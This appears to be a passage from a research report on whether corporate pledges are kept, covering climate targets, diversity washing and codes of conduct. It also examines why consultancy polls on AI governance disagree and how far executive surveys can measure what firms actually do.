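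The main weakness is that only 42 of the 2,950 firms were members. Ratings also depend on what analysts notice, and journalists may look harder at the factories of a company that displays the UN's name. Berliner and Prakash checked for this and found no sign that members' concerns received extra scrutiny. But their model for this check could not account for lasting differences between individual firms, and its estimate for concerns was only marginally significant.

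Other researchers had reached more favorable conclusions. Berliner and Prakash describe a 2010 study of the world's 2,000 largest companies, in which Bernhagen and Mitchell found that Compact members were more likely to have an internal human rights policy. The two findings are compatible. Joining the Compact may well lead a company to write a policy, which would appear as an improvement in a study of policies even if nothing changed in the supply chain.

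### Talk about diversity

Most corporate statements, unlike membership of a programme, vary in degree. In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) measured how much US public companies talked about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) by counting related terms in about 1.4 million documents that the companies filed with the financial regulator between 2008 and 2021. They compared this with estimates of each company's workforce from Revelio Labs, a data firm that collects online profiles and infers sex and race from names and locations. The sample had 47,334 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

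Talk about diversity increased about fivefold over the period, while the workforce changed only modestly. Firms with more women and non-white employees talked about diversity more, but staff make-up explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much firms talked about it.

Baker and colleagues ranked firms each year on both measures and called a firm a "diversity washer" if it ranked higher for talk than for diversity. This method would put about half of all firms in the category even if every firm were sincere, so the label sounds harsher than it is. But it does predict penalties for discrimination. The odds of a penalty in a given year were about 38 per cent higher for diversity washers than for other firms of similar size and finances in the same industry. Penalties appeared in under 3 per cent of the observations with data, so even the higher odds amount to few cases.

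Baker and colleagues followed the firms over time, which let them test whether firms talk about diversity because they intend to improve, as the idea of aspirational talk suggests. Diversity washers used more forward-looking language than other firms, but their workforces became slightly less diverse by comparison. The gap after one year was only 0.07 percentage points across all staff. Among junior employees, whose numbers a firm can change fastest, it reached 1.4 percentage points after three years.

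Investors and rating agencies nonetheless seem to have believed the diversity washers' claims. These companies received higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from two large rating agencies, and ESG funds held more of their shares.

These results mostly come from comparing different firms. Many of them disappear when Baker and colleagues compare each firm with itself over time, although they report that the hiring result remains. The study shows that firms that talk a lot relative to their diversity tend to have worse records, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when a firm starts talking more. The workforce estimates are also probably more accurate for office staff than for warehouse staff, who are less likely to have an online profile.

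### Climate targets that expired in 2020

A target with a number and a date is a better test of a firm's word than a general statement, because the firm eventually either meets it or misses it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 firms worldwide that had promised to cut their carbon emissions by 2020. They took the targets and emissions from CDP, which collects climate data from companies, then looked for any public account of the outcome.

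| Outcome | Firms | Share | Press release about the outcome | Media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target counts as disappeared if the firm set it for 2020 and had not disclosed the result by 2021. For example, when 2020 arrived, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its target for that year in its financial statements and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

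Firms disclosed 721 outcomes, of which 633, or 88 per cent, were successes. Another 320 targets disappeared. Where a firm had stated a disappeared target as an absolute amount of emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the firm's own data, and 63 per cent of these targets would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320, about 290 firms would have fallen short, rather than 88.

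Some firms had better reasons for dropping a target, such as replacing it with a stricter one. As a group, the firms whose targets disappeared cut their emissions by about as much as those that met their targets, but they had been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent happened in 2020.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between firms that missed their targets and firms that met them in share price reactions, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, but announcing a target had improved media sentiment and ratings. Share prices did not react to these announcements, although they did react to the incentive plan announcements that Westphal and Zajac studied.

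Of the 78 sustainability reports the researchers could find from firms that had missed their pledges, only 26 acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures, and all three companies had admitted them. Shares in two of these companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 6 and 4 per cent relative to expectations around the time of the news. Two cases prove little, but other managers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose a missed pledge.

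The study's main weakness is that its emissions data were reported by the firms themselves, which chose to answer CDP's questionnaire. It also has no comparison group of firms without targets, so it can't show whether having a target reduced emissions. Lockdowns may have helped some firms hit a 2020 target they would otherwise have missed.

### Firms that report their own violations

Admitting a violation is very different from announcing a target. The EPA's Audit Policy encourages such admissions by reducing penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. Sceptics feared that companies would confess to trivial faults to keep inspectors away.

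Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this with US government records on industrial facilities. They found that the EPA inspected facilities less after they reported a violation. But those facilities then complied better with regulations and improved their environmental performance, compared with similar facilities that had not reported one, so the regulator's trust seems to have been justified. The environmental result matters because fewer inspections could by themselves lead to fewer recorded violations.

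Selection affects this study too. The managers who confessed may have been those who had already decided to clean up, in which case confessing did not cause the improvement. This hardly matters to a regulator choosing which facilities to inspect, because a confession is useful as long as it identifies a firm that will improve. It matters much more to a government considering mandatory reporting, since reluctant firms may not respond the same way.

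An admission may be more informative than a pledge. A firm that admits a fault gives the regulator evidence against itself and identifies a specific problem that an inspector can check, whereas any firm can send a letter of support to the UN, whatever the state of its factories.

### Programmes and codes that changed behaviour

Some voluntary programmes have worked. Berliner and Prakash cite the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that firms that joined cut their releases more than firms that did not. Unlike Responsible Care, the programme set numerical goals for results, and anyone could follow progress in the Toxic Release Inventory. Responsible Care seems to have improved after the industry began to require outside certification. Berliner and Prakash report that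 Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found members polluting less than non-members after the change.

The evidence on company codes of conduct, which have existed for decades, is harder to interpret. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*. Of these, 35 per cent found codes effective, 16 per cent found a weak relationship, 33 per cent found no significant relationship and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study suggested that a code could do harm.

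Kaptein and Schwartz explain that the studies defined codes and effectiveness differently and used different methods. For example, some asked employees about their own behaviour, while others asked what people thought of the code. The results therefore don't show that codes work about a third of the time. Kaptein and Schwartz also warn against treating all codes alike, since one company may write a code and never mention it again, while another may train staff in it and discipline those who break it.

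McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield (1996) found evidence that this difference matters. In *The Influence of Collegiate and Corporate Codes of Conduct on Ethics-Related Behavior in the Workplace*, they surveyed graduates of two colleges who were working in business. Graduates whose employers had a code reported less unethical behaviour, and they reported even less when the employer had put the code into effect more firmly. The study relied on self-reports, so some graduates may have reported less misconduct because the code had taught them what not to admit.

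An experiment avoids the selection problem because the researchers decide who sees the code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, and compared their answers with a control group's. The code had no observable effect on the answers.

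A sample of 168 people could miss a small effect, and answering a questionnaire is not much like objecting to a manager's deadline. The experiment also tested only the effect of reading the code for a few minutes, which would probably be small if codes work mainly because employers enforce them and colleagues expect people to follow them. For AI companies, the result is evidence against the idea that publishing principles will by itself change what engineers decide. It doesn't show what would happen at a company that uses its principles to decide promotions or stop releases.

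### Applying these methods to AI

The climate and diversity studies suggest that outsiders reward companies for announcing pledges but rarely check whether they keep them. Most AI principles are vaguer than an emissions target, so they will probably be even harder to check.

Researchers could apply Jiang and colleagues' method to AI commitments with little change. They could list every commitment that has a date, such as a promise to publish a test report before a model's release, and later record whether the firm kept it, admitted missing it or stopped mentioning it. They would need archived web pages but no measure of safety. The emissions study also shows why missing answers need their own category.

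Measuring the effect of AI commitments is much harder. King and Lenox could add up pounds of chemicals that factories had to report under a common definition, and they doubted that anyone could repeat their study in most other industries. Most AI safety practices have no comparable unit of measurement, and a year without an accident is little evidence of the quality of a developer's tests. The toxicity of arsenic was also the same in 1996 as in 1990, but a developer may replace its main model several times in six years. A rise in reported failures could therefore mean that the models have become more dangerous or that the tests have improved.

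Researchers who study the leading AI developers may also lack a comparison group. Economists could compare Responsible Care members with other chemical firms because most firms never joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. If the few companies that build the most capable models all sign a pledge in the same month, researchers can still compare each company before and after it signed, but many other things about AI will have changed too.

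One substitute is to follow Baker and colleagues and compare how much a developer says about safety with how many of its employees describe safety work in their online profiles. This would at least reveal a company that talks a great deal about safety but employs hardly anyone to work on it. However, it measures effort rather than risk, and a firm could improve its score by changing job titles.

Researchers have better prospects of checking deployers' pledges. An employer that screens applicants with software produces thousands of decisions, and a lender can see who repays. Thousands of such companies exist, and many have made no public commitment about AI, so researchers could use them as a comparison group. With access to hiring records, a researcher could compare employers that promise human review with similar employers that do not, count how often a person overturned the software's recommendation,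 and check whether the change was right. Access is difficult because no law like the one Congress passed after Bhopal requires every employer to publish those numbers in a common form.

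## What do consultancy polls report about AI governance, and why do they disagree?

Outsiders rarely see companies' records, so many of the published figures on AI governance come from polls. A consultancy, accounting firm or trade body pays for a survey of a few hundred managers and publishes the percentages, which journalists often repeat as facts about companies. In recent polls, the share of organisations with some kind of AI policy ranges from 18 to 98 per cent.

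### From 18 to 98 per cent

The highest figure comes from a survey that the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released in September. Of the 202 senior decision-makers it surveyed at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98 per cent reported a formal AI governance policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). The American Arbitration Association, which runs arbitrations for businesses, surveyed 500 senior legal and business leaders and put the share with formal AI principles or policies at 87 per cent (AAA-ICDR Institute, *The AI Governance Gap*).

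PEX Network, which runs events for managers who redesign business processes, got a much lower figure from a survey of just over 200 professionals. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports that 43 per cent had a policy, 25 per cent were still introducing one and 29 per cent had none. The article also cites two lower figures, from ISACA, a professional association, and Checkmarx, a software security company. ISACA found that 31 per cent of organisations in its European survey had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, and Checkmarx found that 18 per cent had policies on AI coding assistants.

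Other polls asked how good the governance was. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) and Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) asked managers to judge whether their organisations could pass an audit. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scored organisations' answers on the consultancy's own four-level maturity scale. The sponsors mostly paraphrase their questions, so the table uses those paraphrases.

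| Sponsor | What it sells | Respondents | Question, as paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | Audit, assurance and consulting | 202 decision-makers at large US public companies | Has a formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| | | | Bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline | 47% |
| AAA-ICDR Institute, May 2026 | Arbitration and mediation (parent body) | 500 legal and business leaders | Has formal AI principles or policies | 87% |
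| | | | Says they work effectively in practice | 22% |
| Schellman, April–May 2026 | AI audits and certification | 525 US staff involved in AI governance | Could pass an AI compliance audit today | 74% |
| | | | Has a formal AI governance policy | 57% |
| PEX Network, 2025/26 | Business events | More than 200 professionals | Has an AI governance policy | 43% |
| McKinsey, December 2025–January 2026 | Management consulting | About 500 organisations | Scores at level three or higher on governance | About 30% |
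| Grant Thornton, February–March 2026 | Business advice | 950 senior leaders | Strongly confident of passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days | 22% |

Company size explains some of the spread. EY surveyed only large listed companies, which have legal departments to write policies. But size can't easily explain the 30-point gap between the American Arbitration Association's figure and Schellman's, because both polls covered only organisations with revenues of at least $100 million. The Association counted principles as well as policies, and principles are easier to write. Wording also mattered within Schellman's poll, where 57 per cent of respondents reported a formal AI governance policy but 64 per cent reported a formal policy on acceptable use of AI, actively communicated to employees.

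EY's surveys alone cover almost the whole range of reported figures. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. EY's *How are organizations addressing AI risks to reshape their governance?* reports that fewer than a third of respondents had a well-defined governance model. EY and Oxford Economics later surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only 6 per cent could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

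These findings are consistent with the 98 per cent, since a company can have a policy and still lack control over most of its agents. But someone could cite EY to argue either that AI governance is nearly universal or that it hardly exists.

### Could the company pass an audit?

In Grant Thornton's poll, 78 per cent of executives were not strongly confident that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Schellman reports that 74 per cent of its respondents believe their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. Schellman began its fieldwork less than four weeks after Grant Thornton finished, so companies had little time to improve.

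Most of the contradiction probably comes from which answers each firm counted as a yes. Grant Thornton's 78 per cent includes everybody who was less than very confident, even those who thought their company would probably pass. The American Arbitration Association asked whether organisations could produce sufficient evidence of their AI governance decisions for regulators, auditors or courts, and 22 per cent of respondents were very confident and 72 per cent somewhat confident. Depending on how it grouped these answers, the Association could truthfully have reported that 78 per cent lacked strong confidence or that 94 per cent had at least some.

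Grant Thornton's results would match Schellman's 74 per cent if two-thirds of the 78 per cent believed, less firmly, that they could pass. In the Association's poll, more than nine in ten of the equivalent group were somewhat confident. The cut-off could therefore account for the whole difference, but confirming this would require Grant Thornton's full breakdown of answers.

The two firms also surveyed different people. About 41 per cent of Grant Thornton's respondents worked in operations, 33 per cent in finance and 25 per cent in IT. Schellman surveyed people who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. They should know more about their company's controls than a finance director does, but many of them were in effect assessing their own work.

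Respondents may also have understood the audits in the two questions differently. An "independent AI governance audit" suggests an outside reviewer asking for evidence. A "compliance audit" could mean a check against whatever rules already apply, and 89 per cent of Schellman's respondents said they had taken action to prepare for US regulations. If neither question named a standard, respondents had to decide for themselves what the audit would involve before predicting its result.

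Grant Thornton got more pessimistic results even though it asked about an easier target. A company that can pass an audit today can presumably also pass one within 90 days. Perhaps the deadline made the audit feel more real to respondents.

Schellman's figures also give a reason to doubt its respondents' optimism. 74 per cent say they could pass an audit, but only 57 per cent have a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17 per cent of respondents (about 90 people) expect to pass without one. Some may have good unwritten controls, but an auditor would probably start by asking for the policy.

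### Nearly everyone loses money, or hardly anyone does

The polls differ even more on how many companies report harm from AI. GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* describes an EY poll in which 99 per cent of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, averaging about $4.4 million. In McKinsey's survey, about 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI-related incident. According to Neely, 36 per cent in EY's September survey had experienced an AI incident with material negative effects.

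The most common causes of loss in the poll with the 99 per cent figure were failure to comply with AI regulations, "sustainability setbacks" and biased outputs. A company could count a missed energy target as a loss but not as an incident. Even so, it is hard to believe that nearly every large company lost money to AI while nine in ten had no incident to report. Respondents must have understood at least one of these questions differently from how readers of the results will.

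### Turning opinions into facts

No auditor inspected the companies in either audit poll, but both sponsors reported their results as if one had. In Grant Thornton's survey, 74 per cent of respondents from organisations with fully integrated AI were very confident of passing an independent governance audit, against 7 per cent of those still piloting it. Later in the report, Grant Thornton describes the first group as "10 times more likely to pass an independent governance audit". The survey measured executives' confidence, and their companies' chances of passing could differ by much less, or not at all.

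Grant Thornton also calls the companies it surveyed "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey". But the survey ran once, over less than four weeks, so it compared different companies and followed none of them over time. Executives at companies with fully integrated AI were more likely to report revenue growth (58 per cent against 15 per cent), which Grant Thornton credits to governance. It is just as possible that well-run, profitable companies can afford both the AI and the governance, or that executives who are pleased with their AI programme rate everything about it highly.

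Schellman did something similar in its headline, claiming that 74 per cent of enterprises consider themselves ready for an audit but "Only 27% Actually Are". It repeated the claim on the download page for its *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026). The 27 per cent are the respondents who described their own governance programmes as fully mature, so Schellman used one self-rating to disprove another. The two answers are also compatible, because an organisation can meet an auditor's requirements and still have things to improve.

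EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of department-level AI initiatives operate without formal approval or oversight. The figure comes from 500 executives describing their own companies, not from a count of projects. Senior staff are least likely to know about unapproved projects, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

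The same release reports that 85 per cent of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting. The other 15 per cent chose exhaustive vetting before launch together with total regulatory alignment. The release reports only these two answers, and they add up to 100 per cent, so a company that tests its products carefully but not exhaustively seems to have had no option except the one that favours speed.

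Trade journalists then tend to drop any remaining qualifications. Recamara, in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, treats Grant Thornton's opinion data as exposing a weakness inside companies. Gaetano (2026), in *Overconfidence in AI governance means safety takes a back seat to speed*, draws a conclusion about what companies prioritize from survey data.

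One EY poll (EY, 2025) tested senior executives' knowledge instead of asking for their opinions. It asked them to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12 per cent answered correctly. Among chief risk officers, who are ultimately responsible for these risks, the figure was 11 per cent. EY decided which answers were right, and a sensible executive might disagree with some. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any poll in which executives judge whether their own company's controls are adequate.

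### What a single percentage hides

Grant Thornton set quotas of 100 respondents for each of nine industries, and 50 for banking. Private equity funds therefore count for as much as manufacturers and twice as much as banks, and four financial industries make up 37 per cent of the sample. Quotas like these make each group large enough to compare with the others. But unless the sponsor weights the groups by their real size, the total doesn't describe American business as a whole. Grant Thornton doesn't mention weighting in its method note, and Schellman says it did not weight its results.

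A poll's overall result also depends on which executives answer. In Grant Thornton's survey, 54 per cent of chief operating officers were concerned about regulatory and compliance uncertainty over AI agents, compared with 20 per cent of chief information and technology officers. Technology chiefs were also five times more likely than operations chiefs to say the workforce was fully ready to adopt AI.

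The sample included 390 people from operations and 234 from IT. If those rates of concern held throughout both groups, the combined figure would be 41 per cent. If the group sizes were reversed and the rates stayed the same, it would be 33 per cent.

Grant Thornton interprets the disagreement over workforce readiness as two views of the same organisation. Its method note doesn't say that it paired executives from the same companies, so differences between companies could explain some of the disagreement. But if job title matters this much, a poll of technology chiefs will make AI governance look healthier than a poll of the people who run the business with AI.

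Averages can mislead in a similar way. McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026. But organisations that made a specialist governance role or audit and ethics teams clearly responsible for AI averaged 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. McKinsey also added a category for controlling AI agents in 2026, and organisations scored relatively poorly on it. If the new average includes that category, scores on the older categories rose by more than 0.3.

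### What the sponsors sell

Most of these sponsors sell help with the problem their polls describe. Schellman certifies companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and found that companies overestimate how ready they are for an audit. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises a service that offers evidence, controls and human oversight. Grant Thornton ends its report with five questions and tells readers that a single "no" places them in the "AI proof gap".

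In EY's September survey, 92 per cent of organisations that put AI deployments through formal assurance review found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions. The result is particularly convenient for EY, which sells assurance. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) is EY's own account of the survey, and McLain helps lead AI work in the firm's assurance business. The finding may well be true, and it concerns the fifth step between a promise and a safer outcome, where a control changes a decision. But companies that pay for a review may be the ones that already suspect a problem, so the rate might be lower elsewhere.

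A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. That interest probably affects which questions the sponsor asks and which answer goes in the headline more than it affects the data. A firm that sells governance services benefits from news of a gap that is alarming but that clients can close. It has little reason to publicise a finding that most companies are doing fine or that outside advice makes no difference.

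The American Arbitration Association's business depends on being neutral, yet it reported that only 11 per cent of respondents rated neutrality as a top factor in an outside adviser's credibility.

### Consultancies citing consultancies

A figure can look better supported than it is when other sources repeat it or compare it with polls that asked something different. Neely's summary and Gonzalez's (2026) *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* both repeat the claim that 47 per cent of companies bypassed their own governance, but both take it from the same EY survey, in which 47 per cent would be about 95 people. The article on PEX Network's poll describes its 43 per cent as in line with ISACA's 31 per cent and mentions Checkmarx's 18 per cent as similar evidence, although the three polls asked about different kinds of policy.

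Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga (2025), in *Easy to read, easier to write*, examined the references in consultancy reports on the use of AI in business and policymaking. They found the quality of evidence often unsatisfactory. Consultancies cited one another's reports, relied on surveys without explaining how they were conducted, or gave poor references or none. They also found that the reports appear quickly, are easy to obtain and concentrate on solutions for clients, which they counted as strengths.

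Saleem, Dhuey and colleagues (2023) collected 234 reports on the skills workers will need in future for *Analyzing referencing patterns in grey literature*. Large consultancies published 79 of them, and international organisations such as the OECD published the rest. In the median consultancy report, 38 per cent of the references were to the firm's own publications, compared with 18 per cent for the international organisations. Among sources that appeared at least twice in the collection, the median share of scholarly work was zero for consultancies and 36 per cent for international organisations. The study covers a different subject and ends in early 2020, but several of the same firms now publish polls on AI governance.

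Some recent consultancy reports have contained false references. KPMG withdrew a report that had circulated for roughly eight months, and EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* counts it among several cases of consultancies publishing AI-generated information without checking it. Before the withdrawal, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had repeated the report's claims, and chatbots were citing it, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*. The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) describes four PwC reports with made-up sources, one with a web address ending in "chatgpt.com".

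In these cases, firms that advise others on responsible AI failed to check their own use of it, which is itself a gap between commitment and practice. The cases concern references and are not evidence that anyone invented poll responses.

### What the polls do well

Consultancies publish polls quickly. EY released its March poll of technology executives 15 days after fieldwork ended, while many academic studies of corporate pledges appear years after the events they describe. When AI agents spread through companies within a year or two, even a rough early figure is useful. Some sponsors also repeat their surveys, and if they keep the questions and the type of respondent the same, the trend can be informative even when the individual figures are wrong.

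Executives' admissions that their company bypassed its own governance are more informative than claims of good practice, as with the facilities that reported their own violations to the EPA. Some executives who know of a bypass will keep quiet, so EY's 47 per cent may be an underestimate for the kind of company it surveyed. But the question covers any bypass at any point, so a company that skipped one review counts the same as one that skips them all.

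Executives can give unflattering answers about AI governance without admitting any fault of their own. In Stacker's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), 91 per cent of executives say they have policies and 79 per cent say that employees get around them. Those executives are describing other people's misconduct, and a compliance manager might even welcome the figure when asking for a bigger budget. It is easier still to agree that governance in general should improve, because a manager can do so without revealing anything about the company. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of 3,600 decision-makers point to a governance gap. IBM found that 77 per cent of technology executives thought AI adoption was outpacing governance, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as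 Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026).

Comparisons between answers from the same respondents are usually more reliable than any single percentage. In the American Arbitration Association's poll, 72 per cent of organisations said they applied governance while developing and testing an AI system, but only 37 per cent did so when deciding whether it was ready to deploy. Forty-four per cent applied it when monitoring a system after deployment, and 4 per cent when retiring one. Overconfidence might inflate all four figures, but it would not easily explain the sharp drop after testing.

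The 65-point drop from organisations that have principles or policies to those that say their governance works comes from the same poll. Part of that drop is due to the poll's wording, because another 56 per cent said they had good structures but inconsistent execution, and they might have answered "yes" if the only options were "yes" and "no". The 20 per cent who saw a significant gap between policies and practices are a more cautious measure of how many respondents think their governance is failing.

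Questions about specific powers are better still, because a researcher could check the answers. In its March poll, EY asked executives whether the people in charge of AI governance or ethics can halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that fails the company's safety and ethical rules. Half said these people have full independent authority to do so, and 42 per cent said it would take the board or the chief executive. A researcher could compare those answers with a company's written rules and ask when anyone last used the power.

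### An official survey for comparison

Governments also run surveys, and they have no consulting services to sell. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has long chosen businesses at random for its survey series on cyber security breaches, and the latest edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), included new questions on AI. About 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24 per cent of those had cyber security measures to manage the risks, according to the summary *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. Alston Privacy notes that a third of the same group had no plans to introduce any.

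Multiplied together, the two percentages imply that about 7 per cent of all UK businesses have security measures for AI. techUK's *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026* reports that almost half of businesses said AI was not currently relevant to them, and that medium-sized and large businesses were more likely to be adopting it. The consultancy polls mostly leave out small firms, so their sponsors should not present the results as true of "business" or "organisations" in general.

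The UK government asked about security measures, which are controls, while EY asked whether a policy existed, so the government's 7 per cent is not a corrected version of EY's 98 per cent. The British figure also includes businesses that were only considering AI and may have had nothing to secure yet, so the share among businesses already using AI could be higher. To find out how much of the difference comes from sampling, the department would have to ask its own random sample EY's question and report the answers from large companies separately.

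## How far can an executive survey measure what a firm does?

Choosing businesses at random, as the UK government does, removes one source of error from a survey of AI governance. Errors remain when firms decline to answer, when people understand the questions differently, and when respondents don't know the answer or would rather not give it. Economists have studied these errors most closely in surveys that ask a simpler question, whether a firm uses AI at all. Even on that question, two well-regarded US surveys produced figures of 18 and 78 per cent for late 2025.

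### Counting firms or counting employees

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports both figures. The 18 per cent is a share of firms, from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The 78 per cent comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives. This survey weights each firm by its number of employees, so the figure estimates the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI.

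Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1 per cent of firms use AI, but about half of all employees work for a firm that does. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms but account for 56 per cent of employment, and they are the heaviest users of AI.

Weighting explains only a modest part of the gap. Counting every firm in the Atlanta survey equally lowers the figure only from 78 to 69.4 per cent. The Atlanta sample also leans towards larger firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of US firms and 90 per cent of Census respondents, but only 38 per cent of Atlanta respondents. Allen thinks these sampling differences, together with large firms' heavier use, probably account for a considerable share of the gap.

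Some of the difference must have another cause. In the Atlanta survey, firms with fewer than 50 employees and firms with 50 to 99 used AI at fairly similar rates, and together they made up 53 per cent of the sample. Even if every larger firm in the sample used AI, about 42 per cent of these smaller firms would have to use it for the total to reach 69.4 per cent. That is more than twice the Census figure, which mostly describes small firms. The two surveys also asked different people different questions, which probably explains much of the rest.

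Anyone who surveys AI governance faces the same choice about weighting. If large companies have written policies and small ones don't, the share of firms with a policy will be far below the share of employees who work under one. A regulator needs the share of firms to plan inspections, but something closer to the share of employees to estimate how many people a policy covers.

### Firms that do not answer

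The Census Bureau sends its survey to groups of 200,000 firms and gets about 20,000 answers, roughly one in ten. The sampling error on a figure of 18 per cent is then only about half a percentage point, but nonresponse could cause a much larger error. If 10 per cent of the firms that don't answer use AI, the true figure for all firms is about 11 per cent, and if 25 per cent do, it is about 24. The Bureau can correct for differences in size and industry, which it knows for every firm on its list, but it can't know how nonrespondents would have answered.

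Polls of executives often use online panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, and these people may differ from other managers in ways that nobody has measured. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the Australian government, used such a panel to survey 418 people who make decisions about AI at organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing it. The organisations scored an average of 43 out of 100 for their responsible AI practices.

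Fifth Quadrant, a research firm, also put the questionnaire online as a self-assessment tool, and the nearly 250 organisations that chose to complete it averaged 44. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* treats the agreement between the two groups' averages as a sign that 44 is a fair estimate for the country as a whole. But neither group was a random sample, and the similar averages hide large differences.

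| | Panel | Self-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 43 | 44 |
| Organisations in the lowest band | 17% | 31% |
| Organisations in the highest band | 12% | 21% |
| Have engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Have a way to put things right if AI harms the public | 30% | 21% |
| Have specific oversight measures for autonomous AI | 23% | 17% |

The tool attracted more organisations at both extremes, and its users had more involved leaders but weaker controls. A researcher who used one group to describe the other would get the average right but misjudge the spread, how involved leaders were and how strong the controls were.

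### A change of wording

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". A baker who used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured use rose from about 10 to 17 per cent of firms, and attributes the jump to the new wording rather than a sudden surge in adoption.

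The old wording also distorted comparisons between industries. Allen reports that the new wording raised reported AI use by 10.6 percentage points (47 per cent) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159 per cent) in manufacturing. These figures imply that professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

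Before the change, economists were puzzled that 35 to 40 per cent of US workers said they used AI at work while only 5 to 7 per cent of firms did. Several early papers concluded that firms were slow to adopt AI. The St. Louis Fed economists now think the narrow question caused most of the apparent gap.

The new American question may still miss many firms that use AI. The official European survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. If the same pattern held in the United States, the 7 per cent of firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34 per cent used it for some purpose, but half that share reported doing so in answer to the new question.

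A list probably reminds people of things they would not otherwise think of as AI. The Census Bureau has added a supplement that asks about 15 business functions separately (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). The Bureau planned to test its new AI questions in interviews before using them, to see whether they measured what they were supposed to. Similar interviews would have been useful before the Grant Thornton and Schellman polls on audit readiness.

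### What one executive can know

Most business surveys rely on a *key informant*, one person whose answers researchers treat as facts about the whole firm. In the last four Census surveys of 2025, about 10 or 11 per cent of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Allen considers them too few to explain much of the gap between surveys. It is also somewhat reassuring that people who don't know will say so when the form lets them.

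Chief risk officers find it harder to admit ignorance when a pollster asks them about AI risk. Perhaps nobody in the organisation knows the answer, either. *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales examined 26 of the government's largest agencies and found that many had an incomplete view of their AI use because they did not consistently register every use. If an agency has no complete list of its AI systems, no one there can say whether every system was reviewed.

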